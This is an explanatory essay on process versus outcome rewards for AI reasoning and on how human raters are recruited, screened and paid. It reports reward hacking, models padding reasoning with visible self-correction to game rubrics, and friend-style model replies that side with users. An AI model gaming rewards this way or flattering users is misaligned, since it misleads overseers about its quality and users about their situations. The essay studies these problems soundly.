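# Whose endorsement should count when an AI is rewarded for its reasoning

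## How an AI's reasoning is rewarded and where human approval enters

A large language model generates text one token, or small unit, at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next token in a vast body of writing. The model learns a lot about language and facts this way, but it can still produce a plausible wrong solution as readily as a right one. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes as rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Each answer the model produces receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

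When a task has a known answer, a program can check the model's result against it. Reasoning usually has no answer key, so a person or another system has to read it and judge whether it is sound. A developer who trains on a verdict that it is sound is training on that judge's endorsement. A research mathematician, a paid rater with no training in mathematics and a second AI model may each accept a step that one of the others would reject, so the choice of judge partly determines what the model learns to produce.

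### How a score changes a model

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI (2025) described a training method in which the model writes 16 answers to one question and each answer gets a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer ends up at about +1.7 and each wrong one at about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less so. The adjustment covers every token, including the reasoning, even though only the result earned the reward.

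Training of this kind needs a huge number of scores. DeepSeek-AI's run for an experimental model, R1-Zero, went through 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. No pool of raters (people whom a developer pays or asks to judge outputs) could read them all. One way to handle this is to use a reward model, a second model that learns from a limited set of ratings to predict the score a rater would give, and then scores new outputs by itself. The trained model is then rewarded for predicted approval, including on outputs that no rater ever saw. In the OpenAI study *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) warn that the resulting system is "only as reliable as the reward model itself".

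### One solution, marked both ways

Outcome feedback is a reward based only on the final answer or result. Process feedback is a reward based on a judgement of the reasoning or method, often step by step. An algebra problem that Lightman and colleagues showed their raters illustrates the difference. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is three times the numerator minus 7.

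A sound solution starts by letting the numerator be x (line 1) and the denominator be 3x − 7 (line 2). Setting x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 (line 3) and cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7) (line 4). The table shows three ways to finish from there, of which the faulty ones are hypothetical.

| | Sound ending | Slip in the last line | Two errors that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 5 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 5x = 6x − 7 |
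| Line 6 | x = 14 | x = 7 | x = 14 |
| Outcome feedback (answer key: 14) | right | wrong | right |
| Process feedback | all lines correct | first error at line 6 | first error at line 5 |

Grading by the answer key requires no human judge, but it gives full reward to both the sound solution and the one whose errors cancel. It also scores the solution with the slip as a total failure, though five of its six lines are good. Process feedback distinguishes all three solutions only if the reader notices that 2 × 7 is 14, not 7. Almost any adult can check that, but far fewer people can check a step in a number-theory proof or a line of argument in a medical diagnosis.

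Raters in the OpenAI project marked each step positive, negative or neutral. Lightman and colleagues used these labels to train a process reward model, which predicts the probability that each step is correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities, so a single doubtful step can give it a low score. Six steps at 0.99 each give about 0.94, but if the last step drops to 0.10, the score falls below 0.10.

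Lightman and colleagues had to decide whether steps that human raters labeled neutral counted as approved. In one place they describe the label as a mark for ambiguity, for instance when a step is subtly misleading, or valid but a poor suggestion. In their instructions to raters, a neutral step is reasonable and correct but makes no progress. They got their best results by counting neutral steps as approved.

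### Two early comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. It used grade-school problems whose answers are whole numbers. In the most outcome-based setup, the model saw five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions that reached the right number. In the process-based setup, it learned to imitate full solutions from the dataset. Final-answer error rates were close, at 23.5% with outcome feedback and 22.3% with process feedback.

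Raters checked 200 solutions per model that had reached the right answer. They found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions, compared with 11.4% of the process-trained model's. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks in two days, but its reasoning included the statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

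These percentages have wide margins because the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, even in arithmetic that children learn. The 19.8% is an average. Counting only errors that both raters reported gives 7.9%, and counting errors that either rater reported gives 31.7%. For the process-trained model, the same range is 4.8% to 18.0%. The direction of the difference seems believable, and Uesato and colleagues see the same trend across their other setups, but the size of the difference depends heavily on whose marks count.

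Uesato and colleagues also found that a reward model can learn something about the reasoning process from outcome labels. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were right matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched outcome labels only 77% of the time. Training against this reward model, instead of directly against the answer key, cut reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that mathematics may be unusual because wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

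The OpenAI study, about six months later, found a clearer advantage for process feedback on a harder problem set, MATH. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions and released them as PRM800K. They tested reward models by best-of-N selection, in which a fixed model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the pick is checked against an answer key. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. At every N, it beat a reward model trained on outcomes. On questions from recent school and competition exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model.

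Two features of the study's design limit what we can conclude from these figures. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the 78.2% measures how well a reward model picks out good solutions, not how a model reasons after training on approved steps. The large reward models had also learned from different sets of solutions, so the team used smaller models for a like-for-like comparison. Human labels would have been too expensive there, so the large process reward model supplied the labels instead. Process feedback won again, but this comparison, the cleanest in the study, relied on a model's imitation of human endorsement.

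### Which humans?

OpenAI publicised the work on May 31, 2023, in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*. The company said that process supervision, its name for process feedback, has an "important alignment benefit" in that it trains a model to produce a chain of thought "endorsed by humans", and later referred to "a human-approved process". This overstated what the experiment had done, since the labels had trained a reward model and not the model that did the reasoning. It is a fair description of what the method could do, but it doesn't specify which humans are meant.

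The human raters in this case were paid data-labelers. Lightman and colleagues thank the data company Scale and "the many data-labelers who created PRM800K", whom OpenAI admitted only after a screening test. OpenAI showed them the correct final answer but not a worked solution, while DeepMind gave its raters a full reference solution. A rater would have neither for a question that nobody has yet answered, which is where a trustworthy endorsement would be most useful.

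The vagueness of "endorsed by humans" does little harm in school mathematics. Competent people nearly always agree on whether a line of algebra follows, so it hardly matters which of them OpenAI asked. In subjects where competent people disagree or are scarce, the phrase could mean approved by the relevant profession, by the public, or by whoever was available to hire, and each of these would produce a different training signal.

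### What developers reward now

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have since become the norm. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. Most of this training has moved away from human endorsement. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) call verifiable rewards, which are based on checkable results, the "method of choice" for drawing out reasoning. The practical reason, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a program can check the outcome in many reasoning tasks.

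DeepSeek-AI took this furthest with R1-Zero. It rewarded the model for a correct result and for placing its working between the required markers, regardless of what the working contained. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek-AI gave two reasons for leaving out human judgement. The first was that patterns of reasoning that people prescribe might keep a model from finding better ones. The second was that reward models, whether they score outcomes or steps, are open to reward hacking, in which a model under heavy training drifts towards outputs that score well without being good. The first reason is a hypothesis, though the result fits it. The second applies to any judge whose mistakes a model can learn to exploit, including human raters.

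For tasks with no answer key, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Plesner and colleagues describe the usual way to calculate the reward. An AI grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. Suppose a medical rubric gives +5 for advising urgent care, +3 for asking about current medicines and −4 for stating a wrong dose. An answer that advises urgent care but gets the dose wrong earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. A rubric can reward the result, the reasoning or the style, depending on its criteria. If human approval enters at all, it enters through the choice of criteria and weights, before the model answers.

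Human approval sometimes plays no part in writing the criteria used to reward reasoning. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 solve 16,000 problems several times each, sorted the attempts using an answer key, and had the same model write criteria that separated good attempts from bad. The feedback on the reasoning process therefore comes from an answer key and a model. The researchers also warn that existing rubrics tend to reward visible effort, such as self-correction, which a model can add without improving its answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related weakness. AI judges that followed the rubric preferred the model after training, while judges without the rubric preferred it before training.

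Outcome feedback is least applicable to proofs. The problem already states the conclusion, so the reward has to depend entirely on an assessment of the argument. Either a grader reads and scores the proof, or a program checks a version written in a formal language.

### Shown reasoning and the private chain of thought

In the studies of 2022 and 2023, raters marked the same solution that a reader would get. Reasoning models produce two texts. Shown reasoning is the working, proof or explanation that a model presents to its reader, and the private chain of thought is what the model writes for itself before it answers. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI says it does not show the chain of thought to users or developers, except perhaps in summary. It cites competitive reasons and the chance that the text contains material that conflicts with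 those rules. The arrangement continues in OpenAI's more recent models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "a long internal chain of thought" that comes before the response.

A developer has to decide whether a judge scores the model's chain of thought, its final summary, or both. In the later stages of training its full R1 model, DeepSeek-AI scored helpfulness on the summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning, but scored harmlessness on both. It also rewarded the model for keeping its chain of thought in one language. This slightly reduced accuracy, but DeepSeek-AI accepted the loss because people find such text easier to read.

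OpenAI now aims to leave the private chain of thought ungraded during training. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) called the chain "a private space" where the model goes unpunished. In May 2026, in a post that its co-founder Greg Brockman (2026) shared, OpenAI repeated that it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning and disclosed that a limited amount of accidental grading had affected released models. The graders in those cases were language models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. On this view, nobody's endorsement, not even an expert's, should reward the private chain of thought, and the choice of judge matters only for reasoning that is shown.

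### The candidate judges

For shown reasoning, a developer could turn to any of these:

- Lay people, who have no training in the subject. They are easy to find, and they resemble many of the people who will eventually read the model's explanations.
- Trained generalists, whom a developer has instructed and tested on the rating task but who do not practise the subject.
- Domain experts, with professional or research-level competence. They are costly even at the bottom of the scale: Uesato and colleagues kept to a single dataset of grade-school problems partly because of the up-front cost of recruiting people able to judge the working.
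- People whom the reasoning affects, such as the patient in a treatment decision. Their claim to judge comes from having to live with the result, and it does not depend on skill.
- AI graders, which already apply most rubrics.
- Formal proof checkers, programs that accept a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. They need no opinion about the argument, but somebody must first translate the problem into the checker's language, and the checker cannot tell whether the translation is faithful.

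## How the people who rate reasoning are recruited and tested

A developer that wants human verdicts on a model's reasoning has to recruit people, decide which of them are good enough, tell them what counts as sound reasoning and monitor their work. Each decision narrows who the "humans" are in OpenAI's phrase "endorsed by humans". PRM800K is the easiest project to follow from start to finish because OpenAI published both its admission rule and its labeling instructions.

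### Finding raters and checking credentials

AI developers tend to buy rating work from companies that keep a pool of contractors. OpenAI used Scale for PRM800K. A year earlier, it had hired about 40 contractors through Scale and the freelance marketplace Upwork for InstructGPT, a project to train a general assistant on human ratings.

Recruiters often filter first by credentials, which they can check without knowing the subject. Mercor supplies contractors to AI developers. Its job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* is for current or recent master's students, or people with a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution" and two to three years of relevant experience. The work includes writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials for training language models. Mercor screens applicants by résumé, a three-minute interview with an AI and then a short paid assessment.

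Research teams have published more detail than the labs about whom they hired. In three recent datasets, annotators marked errors in mathematical, scientific or logical reasoning, and each dataset had its own requirement for who could annotate. All three are meant to test how well AI judges find errors, so their builders could take more care over each item than a developer who needs labels in bulk for training.

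The annotators with the highest degrees worked on DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long chains of thought from reasoning models. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 74 annotators with a master's degree or a doctorate: 29 in mathematics, 18 in computer science, 10 in chemistry, 9 in physics and 8 in biology. The team recruited some directly as contractors, and the rest came from two suppliers.

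For *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) hired 30 graduate students in science and engineering, plus 10 reviewers, to find errors in 4,000 mathematics questions and 2,000 answers. Candidates needed good English, a mathematics score above a set threshold on their university entrance exam, and the core undergraduate mathematics courses. The questions were rewritten versions of grade-school and competition problems, so these raters had studied well beyond the material they were checking.

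*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set different requirements for its science and logic raters. For physics, chemistry, biology and computer science, the team recruited people with a bachelor's degree in the subject. For logic, a professional annotation company found people with a bachelor's degree, but the team does not specify the field. That is defensible for some of the logic problems, which were designed to be solved without outside knowledge. But a degree in an unspecified subject is weak evidence that someone can spot an invalid inference, so confidence in the logic raters depends almost entirely on the competency test and training that both groups had to complete.

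Even raters with a degree in the right subject may lack the expertise to judge a particular argument. A chemist who works on polymers may be a poor judge of an argument about enzymes. QEDBench, a test of AI systems that grade university-level proofs, went further and matched human graders to proofs in their own fields.

### The screening test

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested raters before admitting them to the main phase of PRM800K. The researchers took a set of model-written solutions and marked which steps in each could reasonably be labeled incorrect. The report calls these gold questions. Each candidate labeled 30 of them and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time to be admitted.

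If each question counts as right or wrong, the 75% pass mark means 23 out of 30. A test this short sorts people only roughly. Someone who would agree with the researchers 65% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-eight chance of passing, and someone who would agree 80% of the time has about a one-in-four chance of failing. A longer test would reduce both errors, but it would cost more and use more gold questions, which researchers have to write and label by hand.

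The score also combines two kinds of error that affect training differently. One rater may accept flawed steps (a high miss rate), while another may stop too early, at a sound step (a high false-alarm rate). Both could score 75%, but a reward model trained on the first rater's judgments would tend to be lenient, and one trained on the second's would tend to be harsh.

The standard that candidates had to meet matters more to the question of endorsement, because a pass shows that a rater agrees with OpenAI's researchers about which steps are wrong. If the researchers mislabeled a gold question, a candidate who judged it correctly would lose a mark. If they tolerated skipped steps that a strict mathematician would reject, strict candidates would do worse than lenient ones. Although the labelers did the reading, the researchers are the real endorsers because they decided in advance what counted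 as a good reading.

This probably did little damage in PRM800K, since competent people rarely dispute a step in school mathematics. The arrangement looks weaker in subjects that a developer's own staff don't know. A lab that wants to screen cardiologists has to get its gold labels from other cardiologists, and somebody has to choose them. They could be screened too, but eventually the developer has to trust someone it hasn't tested.

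*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a precedent for the 75% threshold, in the test used to recruit raters for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive or harmful text, ranked several model outputs by quality, and wrote their own replies to delicate requests. They also stated for which social or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive material. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own labels on the flagging and the rankings, and a score of about 6 out of 7 on the written replies. The test suited OpenAI's aim of finding people with good sense about harm and helpfulness, but it did not check whether a candidate could follow an argument in any particular subject.

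The InstructGPT team also had a second group of labelers, from the same suppliers, who took no screening test. When comparing outputs, these labelers agreed with one another about 77% of the time, against about 73% for the screened group. Screening clearly did not produce a more uniform group, but this doesn't show that it was useless, since people can agree with one another and all be mistaken.

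### Instructions, and what a rater gets to see

PRM800K's raters used definitions of "positive" and "negative" that are stricter than the words suggest. A step counted as positive or neutral only if it was correct, appropriate in context, and limited to computations that were easy to verify. Every other step was negative. A correct step that packed a long calculation into one line could therefore be labeled negative, because a reader couldn't easily check it. The label records whether a step is acceptable to a human reader, which is a little different from whether it is true.

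Lightman and colleagues showed raters the final answer to each problem because it sometimes helped raters clear up their own misunderstandings. They left out worked solutions because they thought these might bias raters towards one way of solving the problem.

Knowing the correct answer probably made the raters' job much easier. In the main phase, the team deliberately showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 13.2% of the solutions in this phase reached the correct answer. A rater who knew the answer and had noticed this pattern would expect a mistake and mainly have to locate it. With an open research question, the rater would have to decide whether there was a mistake at all.

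OpenAI adopted this design after its first one worked poorly. In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, raters assessed several alternative next steps at each point and could write their own if all the alternatives were bad. Many of the alternatives were repetitive, and solutions went through long runs of reasonable steps without making progress. For the second phase, the team generated whole solutions beforehand and ended each task at the first step rated negative. This phase had ten rounds, and the team retrained the reward model between them so that each round gave raters solutions that the newest version had wrongly scored highly.

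For MathDebugger, Liang and colleagues told raters to solve each question themselves before judging the reasoning, using a calculator and reference books if they wanted. Raters then had to name the type of any error and justify their verdict in writing. This is slower, but it forces raters to understand the problem before reading someone else's argument about it. The written justification also gives a reviewer something to check besides the label.

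Instructions for everyday chatbot work can be quite different. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, describes leaked guides for contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations. It reports that a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies. One guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and is written in a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. A rater can assess warmth in seconds but may need an hour to check whether a technical claim is accurate.

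### Checks during the work, and removal

Passing a test once doesn't show that a rater will stay careful for months. In each of PRM800K's ten rounds, OpenAI chose 10 to 20 problems as extra gold questions and mixed them at random into the ordinary work. The researchers used the results to remove raters whose quality had slipped too far, and to write teaching material on common mistakes to help the remaining raters follow the instructions more closely. This material makes the raters more consistent, but it also moves their judgement further towards the researchers' own.

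Raters for PRM800K could give up on a task that was too hard for them. The full release contains 1,085,590 step labels, but OpenAI did not train on the quality-control labels or on labels from tasks that the rater had been unable to complete.

The later teams relied more on having several people judge the same item:

- For DeltaBench, He and colleagues assigned three annotators and two junior reviewers to each item. Five further people made spot checks. The team calls these five algorithm specialists, so the last person to check a chemistry item may not have been a chemist.
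- For MathDebugger, two reviewers checked every label independently. The team threw out all the work of any annotator whose accuracy, measured against the labels that the group finally settled on, fell below 90%.
- For LSR-Ben, three people looked for the first faulty step. If they disagreed, each saw the others' verdicts and reasons and could either accept or rebut them, for up to two rounds. Sun and colleagues dropped an item if no majority emerged.

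LSR-Ben also discarded solutions that its raters had passed as fully sound but whose final answer was wrong. In those cases, the raters had missed an error or, occasionally, the answer key was faulty. This check can't catch a solution that contains a bad step but still reaches the right answer. Discarding the wrong-answer solutions, along with items that never reached a majority, removed about 15% of everything annotated. This made the dataset cleaner but left out many of the cases that qualified people found hardest to settle.

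The procedures mix three kinds of evidence about a rater, which the table separates. A credential shows that a person once learned a subject. A passed test shows that they could give the expected verdicts on a sample of items before the work began. Demonstrated accuracy is a record of how often they catch flawed steps and leave sound ones alone on the task itself.

| Dataset | Credential | Before starting | Evidence of accuracy on the task |
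|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K (2023) | None in the published admission rule | 30 gold questions, 75% agreement with the researchers | 10–20 hidden gold questions per round |
| DeltaBench (2025) | Master's degree or doctorate | Shared training | Overlapping items, reviewers, spot checks |
| MathDebugger (2025) | Graduate student in science or engineering | Exam scores, coursework and other screening | At least 90% accuracy against adjudicated labels |
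| LSR-Ben (2026) | Bachelor's degree, in the subject for science | Competency test and training | Three raters per item, comparison with the answer key |

MathDebugger's rule comes closest to requiring demonstrated accuracy, because it applies to the real items and states a minimum score. But it judges raters against the verdicts of other people from the same pool and their reviewers, so a rater who shares a blind spot with all of them will still score well. Qualified raters also disagree with one another, so some apparent inaccuracy is a difference of opinion.

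A degree is the easiest of the three to verify, which may be why recruiters rely on it so heavily. But a degree alone doesn't show whether someone will find the error in a model's solution when they are tired.

### The market moves towards professionals

Much early rating work went to people with no special training. The companies that supply raters now advertise for doctors, lawyers, bankers and scientists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier (owned by Scale), DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the brokers that recruit such people for developers including OpenAI and Meta, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Handshake, a careers network for students and graduates, entered the same business in 2025 and could recruit from the master's and doctoral students already in its network.

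Elon Musk's company xAI shifted abruptly from generalists to specialists. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that it had laid off at least 500 of the people who trained its Grok chatbot, mostly generalist "AI tutors". xAI said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. The decision shows that xAI valued expertise, but it isn't evidence that specialists give better ratings, since the company published no comparison of the two groups' work.

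The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reported in August that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, or less than three hours' pay at the $50 to $60 an hour in Mercor's listing for generalists. Pay varies widely. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

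Advertised pay varies widely, even within one category of work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily survey by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, compared roles open to US residents on December 4, 2026. In its category for law, medicine and finance, Surge advertised $300 an hour and a smaller platform, Volga Partners, advertised $24. The board has an interest in drawing attention to such gaps, and the category combines very different jobs. Even so, a twelvefold difference suggests that "expert" covers people of very different standing, so a developer who buys expert ratings needs to ask which experts are providing them.

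The academic datasets are among the cheaper ones. Sun and colleagues paid each annotator $2 an item. Each item took about ten minutes, so the pay was about $12 an hour, above the national minimum wage. With three annotators, a label cost at least $6. MathDebugger cost about $50,000 over two months, or roughly $8 for each of its 6,000 items. DeltaBench cost about $15 an item, for chains of thought that averaged 4,418 tokens.

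The cost of rating reasoning depends on who does it. At LSR-Ben's rate, having one person read each of PRM800K's 75,000 solutions would cost $150,000. If a $400-an-hour attorney also needed ten minutes for each of 75,000 legal arguments, reading them all once would cost $5 million, and second opinions would add to that. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more ratings and better-qualified raters. Developers usually compromise by giving professionals a small share of the work, such as writing rubrics or gold questions, and leaving the rest to other people or models.

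### Where the safeguards fail

The published procedures describe research projects whose builders had strong reasons to be careful. Journalists have found commercial rating work in which a safeguard was missing or had stopped working. Most of these reports rest on leaked documents and a few anonymous workers, so they show that a failure happened but not how common such failures are.

Scale's credential check seems to have failed. In June 2025, Inc. reported, from internal documents, that many unqualified contributors had joined a programme for Google that was supposed to rely on experts, and that some were paid for worthless text. Scale disputed the account and said it had safeguards to remove such work before it reached customers. Those safeguards may have made up for weak screening at entry, but if Inc. is right, Google paid for credentials that some raters did not have.

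TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that contractors rating answers from Google's chatbot, Gemini, had been told to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise, such as a specialised question about cardiology. The contractors, who worked through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, had previously been allowed to skip them. New guidelines told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work.

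The old rule was an important safeguard, although Google has a point about style, and a rater's note of ignorance is useful if someone later acts on it. LSR-Ben's raters could skip any item they felt was beyond them, and OpenAI dropped the labels of PRM800K raters who could not complete a task. Without the option to skip, a person who can't follow the cardiology still has to give a score. They will naturally base it on what they can see, such as clear prose and a confident tone, and it will look the same as a cardiologist's score in a spreadsheet of ratings.

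Time pressure can also undo the benefit of expertise. In September 2025 the Guardian spoke to raters who worked on Google's AI products through GlobalLogic. One said the time allowed for a task had shrunk from 30 minutes to as little as 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response, sometimes more. A good rater can probably check a page of familiar material in 15 minutes. Tracing an unfamiliar claim to its source often takes longer, so a rater may have to approve the claim without verifying it to finish on time.

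In the most recent failure, a human may not have made the judgement at all. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two said that contractors had been fired for using AI to do the work. One of them called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted doing it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

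A rater with a real degree who passed the screening test honestly may still paste a chatbot's verdict into the form. The degree and test result are not evidence of how well the model that produced the rating can judge. The developer pays for a human endorsement but unknowingly trains on a model's, possibly from one of its own models. This may not always make the verdict worse, since a strong model could judge better than a tired contractor, but the human ratings can no longer serve as an independent check on what models approve of.

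Raters who use AI to write their ratings are hard to catch. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". Contractors said the signs include repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and suspiciously fast work. These signs concern who wrote the rating, so a reviewer who relies on them can dismiss a careful rater with an odd prose style or pass a careless one who writes naturally.

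A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they either ignored the results and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. They doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. Hidden gold questions like those OpenAI used for PRM800K should expose random answers fairly quickly and consistent sabotage even sooner. But gold questions work only where somebody already knows the right verdict, and developers have few of them for the open-ended questions they now pay professionals to judge.

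## What experts and lay people each see in the same reasoning

A developer who pays an attorney $400 an hour to rate legal arguments assumes that the attorney will notice things a cheaper rater would miss. Researchers have compared how experts and less expert raters judge the same arguments from debate websites, undergraduate proofs, messages of emotional support and news summaries. The two groups differed every time, but the size of the gap depended heavily on what they had to judge.

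### Everyday arguments

*Argumentation Quality Assessment* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) used 304 short arguments from an online debate portal. Three argumentation experts had already scored each one from 1 to 3 on 15 qualities, such as whether its premises are believable and whether they are enough to support the conclusion. The researchers then paid 102 crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to score the same arguments on the same qualities, and collected ten ratings for each argument.

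Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement used here, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance and negative for systematic disagreement. Between the average lay score and the average expert score, alpha was 0.43 for overall quality and 0.54 for whether the language suited the issue. Agreement was much lower on sufficiency, with an alpha of 0.18 for whether the premises are enough to draw the conclusion and −0.17 for whether the argument does enough to rebut objections. A statistical method that estimates one reliable score from the ten lay scores raised these to 0.31 and 0.19. Some of the disagreement was therefore noise, but even with this method, the crowd and the experts agreed least about rebuttal.

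Wachsmuth and colleagues conclude that the crowd generally did "almost as well as the experts". That seems fair for overall quality, but the experts often disagreed with one another, so the standard is low. The result also depends on collecting ten lay ratings for each argument. The researchers split these into two groups of five and compared each group's average with the experts' ratings on cogency (whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient). Agreement was 0.38 for one group and only 0.05 for the other. A developer who buys one or two lay ratings per output should expect even less stable results. The crowd was weakest on sufficiency, which is mostly what someone judges when deciding whether a conclusion follows.

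Lay people seem to use many of the experts' concepts without any training in them. Wachsmuth and colleagues compared expert scores with 736 pairs of arguments from an earlier project, in which crowdworkers had picked the more convincing argument in each pair and given reasons for their choice. The argument that lay people preferred usually had the higher expert score for overall quality, with a rank correlation of 0.64. Their complaints that an argument was abusive matched the experts' scores for acceptability perfectly. Complaints about a lack of credible evidence matched the experts' scores for how believable the premises were less closely, with a correlation of 0.49.

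For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024), Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues gave the same collection of arguments to 108 undergraduates with no experience in the field. The students agreed with one another about as much as the experts did (0.37 and 0.40), but the two groups agreed less with each other (0.25). The students' 0.37 is inflated because, when an argument had more than three ratings, the researchers kept only the three that agreed best.

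The students also gave high scores more often than the experts did. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which the researchers had simplified for the students. The experts had to judge whether a premise was "worthy of being believed". The students had to judge whether the reasons were believable in the sense that "they could be true", which sounds like an easier test to pass.

### Proofs

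Mathematical proofs are closer to the reasoning that a developer might want to reward. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year mathematics students to decide whether six short proofs were valid, while hidden cameras tracked their eyes. The students had done well in school mathematics and had completed two semesters of proof-based courses, so they were more like the trained generalists whom developers hire than like lay people.

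Three of the proofs contain clear mistakes. The validity of the other three is open to dispute.

| Proof | Problem | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Treats a number one more than a multiple of 3 as divisible by 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | Assumes what it sets out to prove | 0 | 11 |
| 6 | Relies on a false statement about prime factors | 0 | 8 |
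| 2 | Disputed | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | Disputed | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | Disputed | 6 | 11 |

The mathematicians rejected the clearly flawed proofs in all 36 of their verdicts. The students accepted them in 28 of 54, a miss rate of 52% if we count whole proofs instead of steps. The students accepted the disputed proofs, which about half the mathematicians would defend, at almost the same rate, 48%. Their verdicts therefore hardly distinguished the two kinds of proof, which simple leniency does not explain.

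The students were not obviously rushing, since their total reading time did not differ significantly from the mathematicians'. Both groups spent about six minutes in total looking at formulae, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which carry most of the logic. They also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for warrants, the often unstated reasons why one line follows from another.

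The researchers tested this idea on Proof 6, which is supposed to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. They counted how often each reader looked from a line to the one before it and back. The mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at transitions that needed a warrant than at those that did not, while the students did it 5.0 more times.

The error in Proof 6 is the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The number 9 is a counterexample, since its only prime factor is 3. Every student in the study knew enough arithmetic to check this, but eight of them still accepted the proof, presumably because they did not test the claim.

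Eye-tracking is more direct evidence of how experts read than their own accounts, though it shows where people look and not why, and this study used short proofs read by people at one university. Mathematicians in earlier research had reported skimming a proof for its structure before checking the details, but Inglis and Alcock found no sign that their participants did this. One participant told them afterwards that she usually skimmed first, but her eye movements did not match this. A developer who wants to teach raters to read like experts should therefore be wary of relying on experts' descriptions of how they read.

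Telling raters to check an argument may not change how they read it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences in reading behaviour between people told to validate a proof and people told to understand it.

### Messages of emotional support

A reply to someone in distress often contains an argument about what happened and who was to blame. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges scored the replies. The friend-style replies sided with the user more, mainly by agreeing with how the user interpreted events and judged other people. The therapist-style replies more often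 suggested another way to see the situation.

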